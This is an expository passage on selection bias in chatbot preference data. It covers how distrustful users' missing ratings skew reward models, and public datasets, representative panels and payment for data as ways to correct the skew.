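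Reweighting also requires knowing who is wary. A company may know its users' ages and countries, but it has no record of how much each user trusts it. Weighting by age would help only to the extent that, within each age group, users who share want the same answers as users who don't.

### Why a larger sample does not help

Ordinary sampling error shrinks as data accumulate, so it is tempting to think that millions of ratings will outweigh a flaw in who supplies them. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows why they don't by rewriting the error as a product of three quantities:

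error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation across the population between being in the data and preferring A, f is the fraction of the population in the data, and σ is the standard deviation of the preference. The identity is exact however the data were collected, provided the recorded answers are truthful. In a random sample, ρ is close to zero and shrinks as the population grows, but it need not shrink when people choose whether to be included.

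Meng also calculates an effective sample size, the number of people in a simple random sample that would be expected to produce an equally large error:

effective sample size ≈ (f ÷ (1 − f)) × (1 ÷ ρ²)

In the back pain example, f is 0.56 and the correlation ρ is about 0.26, which gives an effective sample of about 19 people, whether the population is a thousand or a hundred million. If the sharing rates were 0.8% and 0.2%, the correlation would be only 0.017, but the effective sample would still be 19. When few people share, a correlation that most researchers would dismiss as negligible can therefore shrink the effective sample as much as one that looks large.

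More data can make matters worse by giving a false sense of precision. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." With 56 ratings in the example's proportions, a standard 95% confidence interval for A's share runs from about 46% to 71%. It includes the true figure of 47%, and a careful developer would conclude that either answer might be more popular. With 560 ratings, the interval runs from about 54% to 63% and excludes the true figure. With 560,000, it extends only about a tenth of a percentage point on either side of the wrong number.

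Researchers had a rare chance to see this happen in surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States, because health authorities had counts of the doses given. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

| Survey | Where it found people | Responses | Weighted by race and education | Overestimate of first doses, mid-May 2021 |
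|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | Active Facebook users | 250,000 a week | No | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | Households with a known mobile number or email address | 75,000 a round | Yes | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | Postal addresses, with internet access for those who lacked it | 1,000 a round | Yes | 4 points |

In April 2021, the Facebook survey's effective sample was smaller than 10 people. Its weighting explains part of the error, because people with no more than a high school education made up 21% of its weighted sample but 39% of US adults, and they were less likely to have had a vaccine. But the Census Bureau weighted its survey by education and race and still overestimated vaccination by 14 points. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one round of the Axios-Ipsos survey using only age and gender, as the Facebook survey largely did. This raised the Axios-Ipsos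 overestimate by one point, to 2 points, compared with 11 for Facebook. So most of the Axios-Ipsos survey's advantage came from how Ipsos recruited people rather than how it weighted them.

The comparison with the CDC figure includes every kind of error, such as people wrongly saying they had received a vaccine, and the surveys worded their questions differently, so part of the error may be unrelated to who responded. Small samples are not always more accurate, since two of three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the CDC figure.

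*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply defending the Facebook survey, accepts that the survey overestimated vaccination. It argues that such a large sample was meant to detect local trends quickly, and that for deciding where to send resources the effective sample was thousands or tens of thousands of responses a week. This defence is fair in principle, because an error of the same size everywhere cancels out of comparisons, but here the error did not fully cancel. The survey also overestimated how fast vaccination was rising, and in March 2021 its ranking of the states agreed only weakly with the CDC's (a rank correlation of 0.31), although the agreement improved to 0.78 by May.

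Researchers have found the same pattern elsewhere. In India, a survey with a median of 25,000 responses estimated vaccination less accurately than one with 2,700, according to *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023). *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) examined a poll on the 2024 US presidential election. The poll's estimates of Donald Trump's vote were within the expected margin in small states such as Vermont, but more than 10 standard errors off in the states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas.

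A chatbot company can't calculate the correlation ρ from its own ratings, because ρ compares people in the data with people outside it, and no authority counts how many people prefer each answer. To find out how wrong its large sample is, the company needs a separate, more representative sample, even a small one.

### When the error disappears

Selective sharing does no harm when the covariance is zero, which happens if trusting and wary people want the same answers or share at the same rate. On many questions, the two groups probably do want the same answers, since a wary person wants a sum done correctly as much as a trusting person does. The harm should be greatest where trust affects what people want, as with how many personal questions a chatbot should ask.

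An error that raises every answer's score by the same amount is also harmless, because only differences between scores matter. For example, Han and colleagues copied extra messages with hearts into Meta's training data until these made up 10% of a million examples. Because the natural rate is about 0.1%, this adds roughly 4.7 to every message's score on the logarithmic scale. It doesn't change the differences between scores or any bias in who gives hearts.

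A reward model can also avoid the error if it can infer from the conversation whether the user is trusting or wary. It could then learn a difference of +0.62 for trusting users and −1.39 for wary ones, and each group would get the answer most of its members prefer. As long as those who share are typical of their group, the number who share in each group would affect only how precisely the model learned each difference.

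In practice, models do this imperfectly. *PAFO* (2026) notes that even reward models that adapt to individual users tend to learn the majority's preferences when the majority dominates the training data. *MixDPO* (2026) reports that in two data sets, a trained model usually distinguished preferred from rejected answers less clearly for education groups that had supplied fewer comparisons. Wary users may be especially hard to identify because they leave out personal details that a model would need.

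### Missing people, missing topics and altered ratings

A group can be well represented in the data overall and still be absent from a topic. Suppose a fifth of everyone's ratings are about health, and wary people share 25% of their ratings on other topics but none on health. Their overall sharing rate is still 20%, so a company that checked only how many wary people contributed would apply the same weights as before and think it had solved the problem. But every rating of the back pain answers would come from a trusting person, so A's share would be 65% before and after weighting. To detect this, the company would have to compare groups within each topic, which takes far more data.

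If nobody shares ratings on a topic, the model has to extrapolate from other topics. It may learn from ratings of restaurant recommendations that people like a chatbot to ask about their circumstances, and then apply this to questions about abortion or debt. The bias formula can't predict the size or direction of such a mistake, because it requires ratings on the topic.

Altered ratings cause errors even when nobody is missing from the data. Suppose everyone in the example shares, but half of the wary people click at random because they don't care whether the company gets useful data. Random clicks favour A half the time, so A's share among wary people rises from 20% to 35%. A's overall share rises from 47% to 53%, and the score difference changes from −0.12 to +0.12. Nobody tried to mislead the company, and reweighting the groups can't correct the error because each group already has its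 correct share of the data.

If people in both groups were equally likely to click at random, A's share would move towards 50%, but B would still win by a smaller margin. Random clicking can reverse the result only when it is more common in one group. To correct for it, a company would need to know how often each group clicks at random. It could estimate this by including some pairs in which one answer is plainly worse.

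### Experiments with missing feedback

Several research groups have trained models on incomplete or unbalanced feedback, although none of the experiments described here varied people's trust in a company. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closest to the example in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*. They took three public data sets of rated answers, classed each answer as good or bad, then hid much of the feedback. A good answer kept its positive signal only if a simulated user acted on it, for example by copying the text, and the chance of acting depended on whether the answer was really good. Good answers that the user didn't act on looked the same as bad answers.

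The researchers then tested each reward model on the complete ratings. The table gives R², the share of the variation in true ratings that a model explained.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat silence as dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Also weight by the estimated chance of a click | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Estimate both liking and the chance of a click | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

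Simple weighting barely helped because it still counted silent users as dissatisfied. The best method, designed by Wang and colleagues, estimates how likely each silent user is to have liked the answer. Its lead over the simplest method on UltraFeedback shrank from about 0.65 to 0.10 when good answers received a click 90% of the time instead of 10%, so missing clicks caused much of the damage. The damage also carried over to chatbots. One model scored 0.84 on HarmBench, a safety test, when trained with the simplest method and 0.93 when trained with the best.

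The proof that the correction is unbiased assumes that the method correctly estimates both the probability that a user likes an answer and the probability that a user who likes it clicks. A company could not easily check this, because a click rate of 10% could mean that half of users liked the answer and a fifth of those clicked, or that a fifth liked it and half of those clicked. The experiment also simulated answers without feedback, but did not simulate people with different tastes who stay away.

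*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) varied how much data two groups with different preferences supplied, and found that a single reward model failed to capture the smaller group's preferences as the balance shifted. If everyone shares, this result is at least consistent with majority voting. Selective sharing is more troubling because it can make a majority look like a minority, as happens to the people who prefer B.

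In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the extreme case by leaving out whole groups. They collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, then trained seven models on one group's ratings at a time, using equal numbers of ratings. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 points less toxic than models trained on men's.

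These effects are consistent but modest for such a drastic exclusion. Replacing a five-point rating scale with a yes-or-no scale changed toxicity slightly more than replacing women's ratings with men's. People within each group disagreed a lot, which limits how much a model can change when a group is excluded. Another AI model scored the results, and because all the prompts concerned gender, the effects could be larger or smaller on other subjects.

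Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested whether ratings from a small balanced group train a better model than ratings from a large self-selected one. They trained one model on all 57,750 comparisons from the 1,394 raters in PRISM, a data set of chatbot ratings. They trained another on 5,737 comparisons from 145 of those raters, drawn by lottery to match US adults on seven characteristics. An AI judge chose which model's answers better followed principles written by a broadly representative group of about 1,000 Americans. The model trained on the small panel won 61.8% of the time, despite using about a tenth of the data.

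Better representation probably explains only part of the panel's success. Sana and colleagues also trained a model on everyone's ratings, weighted by each person's chance of selection for the panel, and it beat the unweighted model only 52% of the time. They prove that this weighting gives the same training objective as the average of all the panels the lottery could have drawn, so if representation alone explained the panel's success, the weighted model should have done about as well. The one panel they drew may have been unusually good, or the model may have benefited from training on each comparison about 20 times instead of twice. Shortening the panel's training did not change the ranking, which counts somewhat against the repetition explanation, but only training on several different panels could rule out an unusually good draw.

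## Whose conversations and preferences existing data sets record

The people in the back pain example are invented. Chatbot companies seldom release their logs, so outside researchers who want to find out who is missing from real data have to work with a few public collections. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), for example, studies conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot and repeats the analysis on the WildChat collection because the Copilot data are not public.

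### Two public logs

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free chatbots through Hugging Face, a website popular with AI developers. For *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected conversations on a free site where people could talk to one model or compare two side by side. They regularly published a ranking of the models to keep visitors interested.

| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
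|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2023 to May 2024 | April to August 2023 |
| Conversations | 1.04 million | 1 million |
| IP addresses | 204,736 | 210,479 |
| What users received | Free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Free use of 25 models |
| What users accepted | A data agreement, then a pop-up about publication | The site's terms of use |
| Account needed | No | No |
| Share of turns in English | 53% | 78% |
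| Most common use | Writing help (62% of a sample of English conversations) | Coding and software |
| User messages flagged as unsafe | 6.1% | 3.1% of a small sample |

In WildChat, 22% of users' IP addresses were in the United States, 16% in Russia, 10% in mainland China and 5% in Hong Kong. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia, mainland China or Hong Kong, so almost a third of the addresses belonged to people who had a practical reason to accept WildChat's terms, whatever they thought of them. The LMSYS release does not give users' countries.

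The two logs differ in what people used chatbots for. Zhao and colleagues warned that their users probably came from the IT community and might ask too many coding questions, but coding made up only 7% of the conversations they sampled. The two teams used different methods, with one classifying opening prompts and the other grouping prompts by similarity. But *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring both collections, also shows more creative writing in WildChat than in the other log.

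A few heavy users account for some of this. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that story-writing was the most common task in a random sample of WildChat conversations, but explanation was the most common when they used only one conversation per IP address. People at 211 addresses used a single prompt for extracting erotic stories 3,903 times in total. A developer who trained on the whole log would give these people far more influence than others.

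What people ask also depends on the model they are talking to. On the LMSYS site, 23% of conversations with Vicuna-33B included a user message that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged, compared with 5% for GPT-4 and 3% for Claude 2. People probably took forbidden requests to the model most likely to comply. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the LMSYS conversations as evaluation sessions, in which people probe and compare models.

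To test WildChat's coverage, Zhao and colleagues trained a small language model on each of several data sets and measured how well it predicted the prompts in the others. For two of the other data sets, only the model trained on that data set predicted its prompts better than the WildChat model did. This shows that WildChat covers most of what other data sets contain, but not that it covers what the public needs, because questions that people avoid everywhere would be missing from all the data sets.

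Later versions of WildChat are larger but harder to interpret. The release analysed in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* runs to July 2025 and has huge spikes in daily conversations and new IP addresses. This activity does not look like ordinary conversation, so the study drops all data from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of it.

### What agreeing to publication selects for

WildChat users agreed that anyone might read their chats, a much larger concession than letting one company use them, as ChatGPT users who permit training do. People who disliked the idea could still leave by pressing "Cancel" in the pop-up, but Zhao and colleagues do not report how many did. Without that number, nobody can calculate how far the refusals could have biased the data.

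The LMSYS site asked for consent in its terms of use, which many people accept without reading. It may therefore have deterred fewer people who did not want their conversations published, and its users may have been less aware that they had agreed to publication.

WildChat's anonymity may also have attracted people with sensitive requests. Sexual content accounted for 89% of the user messages that OpenAI's tool flagged. Mireshghallah and colleagues classified 5,000 conversations, and about 4% of them concerned healthcare.

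The publication terms should reduce the number of sensitive conversations and the anonymity should increase it, so a WildChat figure could be too high or too low for ordinary chatbot users. Which way it is wrong may also depend on the topic. Someone writing erotica loses little if a stranger reads it without a name attached, but someone asking about a custody dispute may realise that the details identify them.

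### OpenAI's "representative" sample

OpenAI can study its own users without asking them to publish anything. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used software to classify what they call a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations. Nearly 80% of the conversations involved practical guidance, seeking information or writing. Computer programming was a relatively small share, so the LMSYS log would have been a poor guide to what most ChatGPT users want.

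The study covers only the consumer product, so it leaves out business accounts. It also excludes deleted conversations, users who gave their age as under 18, and users who had refused to let their conversations be used for training. The sample can therefore represent only the eligible conversations, not everyone who uses ChatGPT. Excluding the users who refused matters most here, because they are the ones most likely to have acted out of distrust.

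Leaving out the conversations of people who refuse training probably has little effect on the main results. Suppose these people account for 7% of conversations, matching the share of users who had opted out in the survey by Malki and colleagues. If the three largest topics make up 80% of the other conversations, they make up between 74% and 81% of all conversations, whatever the people who refuse talk about.

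Estimates for rare topics are less reliable. If 2% of the sampled conversations are about personal feelings, but 10% of those from people who refused are, the true share is 2.6%, and the study understates it by more than a fifth. Deleted chats could add to the error, since people have more reason to delete a conversation about their feelings than one about a recipe.

OpenAI now updates its usage figures regularly. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes Codex and business accounts, and its figures by age include only people who told ChatGPT their age. The page does not mention people who refuse to let their data be used for training, so readers cannot tell whether the figures include them.

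### PRISM

Conversation logs contain little information about who wrote them, so researchers who want to compare groups have to recruit people and ask about their backgrounds. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific and paid them £9 an hour. Two samples matched the UK and US populations on age, ethnicity and gender. The other participants came from 33 smaller national studies, and the whole group was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

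Each participant held about six conversations in English: two on anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening prompt. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest.

People's backgrounds had some influence on what they chose to discuss. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and older people talked more about elections and travel. Across 22 topics, 11% of the estimated differences between groups were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Most differences were too small to detect, and people from varied backgrounds asked very similar questions.

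Preferences also varied between groups. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, and one of Mistral's models ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. But random samples of 100 people also produced noticeably different rankings, so some of these shifts may be due to chance. Even people who asked nearly identical questions, such as whether God exists, disagreed about which answers were good.

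The choice of people and topics can change which model looks best. GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in votes from Chatbot Arena, the comparison site that supplied part of the LMSYS log. PRISM had more varied participants. It also asked them for controversial questions, while Arena users set more practical tasks. The comparison doesn't show which difference mattered more.

### Community Alignment

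Researchers at Meta built a larger collection called Community Alignment. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, report 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people: 1,192 in India, 703 in Brazil, 672 in the United States, 531 in Italy and 505 in France. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Participants chose the best of four answers, first to prompts they were given and then to prompts they wrote, and earned $28 to $90 an hour.

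The researchers aimed to match each country's users of generative AI on age, gender and education, so even a perfect match would have reproduced the gaps in who uses chatbots. The actual match was imperfect. The Indian sample was 69% male, and many people over 55 needed help by video call to use the software. Participants also needed some English to follow the instructions. The researchers then selected 2,215 people who roughly matched their targets for age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance education.

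The set prompts also omit subjects on which wary people's preferences may matter most. The researchers told the model that generated these prompts to avoid physical and mental health, politics and human rights, among other topics. Participants could raise these topics in their own prompts, though the researchers told them not to include anything that could identify them.

Before building the data set, Zhang and colleagues commissioned a separate, nationally representative survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries. Participants saw everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel, and chose among four answers. Three expressed different values. For example, if someone was coping with a loss, one answer might appeal to faith and another to time and friends. The fourth was an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama model.

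People within each country differed widely in the values they preferred, but the five countries looked much alike. This result depends partly on the analysis, because the main figures leave out every case in which someone picked the ordinary Llama answer. People picked that answer 61% of the time in the United States but only 35% in India, so countries did differ in how much people liked a standard chatbot answer, even if they agreed more about the alternatives.

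### How much demographic labels explain

In most of this research, people in the same group disagree a great deal. Ali and colleagues measured how consistently people rated the toxicity of chatbot answers, using a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Agreement within each political, ethnic or gender group was only 0.33 to 0.44. They also report that raters disagreed on 85% of the answers, but that figure is less informative because each answer had about three raters, and a one-point difference between any two of them on a five-point scale counted as disagreement.

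Demographic labels are also a poor basis for guessing what a group thinks. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested AI judges instructed to rate texts as members of particular groups. The instruction moved the ratings toward the group's real views for only 5 of 11 profiles, about what would be expected by chance.

However, a label that explains little about individuals can still affect which answer wins overall. Suppose 56% of one group and 42% of an equally large group prefer answer A to answer B. Group membership explains only about 2% of the variation in preferences. Overall, 49% prefer A, so B wins narrowly. But if the second group doesn't take part, A wins with 56%.

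Groups can also differ mainly on particular subjects. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), people judged whether AI-generated images were harmful. Simulated panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters flagged 24 to 28 cases of bias that other raters had marked as safe, a difference that an average across all images would hide. Women flagged more cases than men in every category, including most of the cases that men flagged. A developer could easily mistake this for a difference in strictness alone.

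### Does changing the raters change the model?

In an early study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues gave finished models questions from US opinion polls and compared the models' answers with those of demographic groups. Some models trained on human feedback leaned left, and models reflected the views of people aged 65 and over particularly poorly.

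This study drew attention to the question, but it did not vary who gave the feedback, and developers have since replaced the models it tested. Poll questions are also an unreliable test of a model's values. Zhang and colleagues cite later research in which models expressed different values in survey answers than in ordinary replies.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared reward models' preferences with opinion-poll answers and with PRISM ratings. How well a model matched people depended far more on the choice of model than on the choice of demographic group. Yet the models tended to match the same groups better than others, with a rank correlation of 0.67 in the poll data. A developer could therefore improve the match for everyone by choosing a better model and still match the same groups least well.

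Changing the raters achieves little if all the answers they compare are alike. Zhang and colleagues showed this with an AI judge that imitated raters who consistently favoured one kind of value. They trained a Llama model directly on the judge's preferred and rejected answers, then measured how often the trained model expressed that value more strongly than the original, with 50% meaning no change.

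| What the simulated raters favoured | Ordinary answers from one model | PRISM's answers from 21 models | Answers written to differ in values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition and religion | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Reason and social change | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Economic and physical security | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Self-expression and diversity | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |

When raters chose between ordinary answers, even those who always favoured tradition had no measurable effect on the model. The same problem could affect people who distrust a company. If every answer to the back pain question asks for a medical history, wary users cannot use their ratings to show that they prefer an answer that doesn't. Recruiting more wary raters would not help until the company also offered them such an answer.

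Experiments with human raters have found that the choice of raters has modest effects on the resulting models. Ali and colleagues found differences of about 3.5 to 5 percentage points between models trained on different groups' ratings, including those of different ethnic groups. Models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.7 points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on Black participants' ratings.

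Differences between groups' ratings may reflect strictness as much as values. Black and conservative participants rated the same answers higher for emotional awareness than White and liberal participants did, and generous ratings give a model fewer examples of what to avoid. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's rating, so a developer who uses only the majority's rating can lose minority opinions even after recruiting the people who hold them.

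Kirk and colleagues used PRISM ratings to simulate a random group of participants choosing its favourite model for everyone else to use. A model chosen by 100 US men tended to suit the US sample less well than one chosen by 100 people drawn from the whole sample. When 100 White participants chose, average satisfaction was at least as high as with a representative group, but people who weren't White were worse off.

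No choice of raters could have satisfied everyone. Even the most popular model in the US sample was people's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others.

### No measure of distrust

Sana and colleagues note that public preference data sets rarely include demographic details as full as PRISM's. Information about trust is scarcer still.

| Data set | What it records about contributors |
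|---|---|
| WildChat | Scrambled IP address, country, state and browser details |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Only the language of the conversation |
| PRISM | Demographics, experience with chatbots, personal values and wishes for how AI should behave |
| Community Alignment | Country, age, gender, ethnicity, education and political orientation |
| Ali and colleagues' ratings | Country, age, gender, ethnicity and political orientation |

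None of these items measures whether contributors trust companies with their data or worry about privacy. PRISM comes closest, because participants described their values in their own words and some may have mentioned privacy. But those who didn't may still care about it.

Without such a measure, researchers can't tell whether distrust caused a gap in the data. In Community Alignment's US sample, only 12% of participants were 55 or older, compared with 18% in the subset selected to match AI users. The project's researchers point to difficult software as the reason. Some older people may also have declined because they distrusted Meta, but nobody asked them about this.

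Adding a question about trust could show that distrustful people are underrepresented in the data, but not that distrust kept them away. Suppose contributors rated their trust in AI companies at 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.0 among the public. That gap could exist because people who use AI often both trust it more and are easier to recruit. To tell whether distrust played a part, researchers would also need answers from people who saw the invitation and declined.

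## Ways to repair or replace the missing data

A company that knew who was missing from its data could give different weights to the people already in it, recruit the people it lacks, pay for data, protect data well enough that more people share it, or replace people's judgments with an AI system's.

### Reweighting

Reweighting is the cheapest option because it needs no new data, but it works only if the people who share their data are typical of their groups.

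Even then, the results become noisier, because a few people's ratings count for a lot. A formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish shows how much precision is left:

effective number of ratings = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

In the back pain example, 480 ratings from trusting people each count as 0.7, and 80 from wary people each count as 2.8. Together they give an estimate about as precise as 364 equally weighted ratings would. If wary people shared only 2% of their ratings instead of 20%, the company would have eight ratings from them, each counting as 24.4. The estimate from all 488 ratings would then be about as precise as one from 48 equally weighted ratings, and one mistaken click by a wary person would count as much as 40 ratings from trusting people.

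A company also has to choose whether to apply weights to ratings or to people. Sana and colleagues first averaged each person's comparisons, so that someone who rated 100 answers had no more influence than someone who rated ten, and then weighted the people. Their unweighted model counted every comparison equally. The weighted model's narrow lead, 52% to 48%, may come partly from averaging by person rather than from a better demographic balance. The lead in average ranking score was twice as large for a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as for one with 1 billion. Commercial models are far larger and might benefit more, but three small models are a weak basis for predicting that.

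Developers can also weight ratings by their apparent quality. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trained two reward models on PRISM ratings from particular countries, and used a general reward model's scores to filter and weight those ratings. This improved performance on the overall test set, but it carries a risk for minorities, because a general model that has mostly learned majority preferences could mistake an unusual but sincere choice for a bad rating.

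### Representative panels

A recruited panel can include people who have never used a chatbot, or who refuse to let companies train on their chats. It can therefore supply judgments that reweighting existing data could not recover.

Sana and colleagues borrowed their method from citizens' assemblies, which choose members by lottery while meeting quotas. They set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. A group that made up 20% of US adults had to make up between 18% and 22% of the panel. Software then looked for the lottery that made the least likely person's chance of selection as high as possible, then the next least likely person's, and so on.

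The panel used so little of the data because no panel larger than 145 could meet these quotas. Only 56 of the 145 had taken part in the US arm of PRISM, so the panel matched the US population on the quotas, but most of its members came from other countries' samples. The model trained on the panel's data still won 57.6% of the time against one trained on PRISM's own US sample of 230 people, though this result also depends on a single draw of the lottery.

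Quotas for age and religion don't ensure that a panel includes enough wary people. Suppose 60% of the population is trusting and 40% is wary, and 60% of trusting people accept an invitation but only 20% of wary people do. A panel of 145 would then have about 119 trusting members and 26 wary ones, instead of 87 and 58. The company could ask applicants how far they trust AI companies with their data and set a quota for that too. But it would need a reliable estimate of that trust across the whole population, and each extra quota makes a large panel harder to fill.

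Panels are better at judging answers than at writing questions. Members know researchers will read what they write, so they may leave out the same private matters that cautious users leave out of their chats.

### Selling data in a marketplace

Companies pay raters, but they could also pay ordinary people for data they have already produced. This might persuade people who refuse to share their data because they get nothing in return.

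In *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data*, Alizadeh and Gilardi (2025) report two experiments with 2,500 US users of X. They asked some participants to donate their X archive to researchers and others to sell it, either to one researcher or to many buyers in a marketplace. Offering money raised willingness to share by 12 to 25 percentage points compared with donation. Participants were 6.8 points more willing to sell in a marketplace than to one researcher. Raising the suggested price from a range of $0.25–$1 to $1–$1.75 did not increase willingness further.

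About 64% of marketplace participants named a price within the suggested range. Alizadeh and Gilardi contrast this with the $5–$10 that earlier studies offered for X data, but the comparison is too favorable to the marketplace. A sale required at least 25 willing buyers, so a person who asked for 50 cents per buyer could have expected $12.50 or more. The suggested range may also have anchored people's answers, as price ranges did in the Facebook experiment. Participants also didn't sell any data, because the researchers never collected the archives.

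Participants were 5.5 points more willing to sell the data to university researchers than to small and medium-sized companies, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.088). None of the buyers in the experiment was a large technology company, so the results don't show how people would respond to an offer from OpenAI or Google.

### Resale by the recipient

People may react differently if somebody else makes money from their data. *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* describes an experiment with 1,188 people from a Cornell University participant pool. They completed a 50-item personality questionnaire, then decided whether to sell their scores, with their names and email addresses attached, to anonymous participants. They chose the lowest price they would accept from five options between $0.01 and $2.99, or refused them all. Each person made this decision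 under four sets of conditions, and the experimenter carried out one of the four.

| What participants knew about the recipients | Refused every price |
|---|---|
| One recipient, nothing about resale | 21% |
| 30 recipients, nothing about resale | 29% |
| One recipient who could profit from the data | 37% |
| One or 30 recipients who could profit by trading the data | 39–42% |

More people refused to sell data to one recipient who could profit from reselling it than to 30 recipients when nobody mentioned resale. Worry about how many people would see the data can't explain this difference. Among those still willing to sell, the asking price rose by $0.39 when a single recipient could sell the data to a third party.

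The size of the effect is less certain, because people who make four decisions in a row may react to the contrast between them. Across all the decisions, the odds of refusing were 2.8 times as high with resale as without it. In people's first decisions, the odds were about 1.6 times as high, and asking prices did not differ. The smaller figure is probably the better estimate for chatbot users, who usually see one policy at a time.

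A marketplace also passes data to many buyers, but it made people more willing to sell. The two results could both hold if people object more to being left out of the profits than to the trade itself. Neither experiment compared the two arrangements directly.

Underpaying for data could also gradually reduce the supply. In *Fairshare Data Pricing for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) modelled sellers who always return after a fair price but may leave after an unfair one. If 90% of sellers return after each underpaid sale, only 35% remain after ten. In the simulations, developers did better in the long run by paying fairly. This result depends heavily on the assumption that underpaid sellers leave, which the study's simulations did not test on real sellers.

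### When one person's data reveal another's

Even a market with honest buyers can set the price of data too low. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) explains this with a model in which each person's data also reveal something about other people. Once others have shared, a person has less left to protect and will accept a lower price.

In a hypothetical example, a company wants to predict the same health trait in two sisters with similar medical histories. The trait has a variance of 1, and its correlation between the sisters, ρ, is 0.9. Each sister's data equal her trait plus random noise, also with a variance of 1. One unit of information would take the company from knowing nothing about a sister's trait to knowing it exactly. The company values a unit at $10, and each sister would pay $20 to keep a unit about herself private.

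If only one sister shares, her noisy data reveal half a unit about her, so she would accept no less than $10. Her data also reveal ρ² ÷ 2, or 0.405 units, about her sister. If the sister then considers selling, the uncertainty left about her is u = 1 − 0.405 = 0.595, and her own data would reveal only a little more:

additional information = u² ÷ (1 + u) = 0.595² ÷ 1.595 = 0.222

She would therefore accept 0.222 × $20 = $4.44. When both sell, each is in this position, so the company can offer both of them $4.44.

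| | One sister sells | Both sell |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest price each seller accepts | $10.00 | $4.44 |
| Total the company pays | $10.00 | $8.88 |
| Value of the information to the company | $9.05 | $12.54 |
| Value of the privacy the sisters lose | $18.10 | $25.08 |

The company would lose money by buying data from only one sister, but it makes $3.66 by buying from both, and it pays less in total than it would for one. Both sisters agree to the sale, yet together they end up $16.20 worse off. In this example the data should not be sold, because the sisters value their privacy twice as much as the company values the information.

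This outcome occurs only if each sister expects the other to sell. If both refused $4.44, neither would want to be the first to accept it, since selling alone would mean losing privacy she values at $10. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that people settle on whichever outcome suits the company best. The sisters would do better if they could agree to refuse, which is an argument for letting people bargain over data as a group.

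The model gives another reason to doubt that people who accept a low price for their data care little about privacy. Other people may already have revealed most of what there was to protect. Competition between companies doesn't reliably solve the problem and can make it worse.

Acemoglu and colleagues propose an intermediary that transforms the data before the company sees them, so that the data reveal nothing about people who haven't shared theirs. This would protect a woman who refuses to share her medical history when her sister shares hers. But it would also remove the information developers need when they reweight data for alignment, because reweighting uses wary people who share to learn about wary people who don't. The conflict is milder when a developer needs only the average preference of a large group, which reveals much less about any one member than her sister's medical history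 does.

### Whom payment attracts

Paying people for their data, like making a consent request more persuasive, can enlarge a data set and still leave it skewed. *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy* (Lin, 2020) measured this by first collecting survey answers and then asking people whether they would share them with a company, which made it possible to see what those who refused had withheld.

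An average payment of 33 cents per item raised the probability of sharing by about 20%. Persuading the most reluctant people would have cost far more. The average participant would have revealed their income for $1.87, but the company would have had to offer $3.82 for 97.5% of them to do so. For a full demographic profile, it would have had to offer $10.34 and $29.72, respectively.

Wealthier participants were more reluctant to reveal their income, and in Lin's simulations a company that relied on the shared data overestimated the proportion of poorer customers. The effect was too small to see clearly in the experiment itself, where the average income of people who shared did not differ significantly from the average for all participants. Across all the items, the people who valued privacy most tended to be male, non-white and less wealthy. Payment can therefore skew data in different directions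 depending on what the company asks for, and the company can't safely assume it knows the direction.

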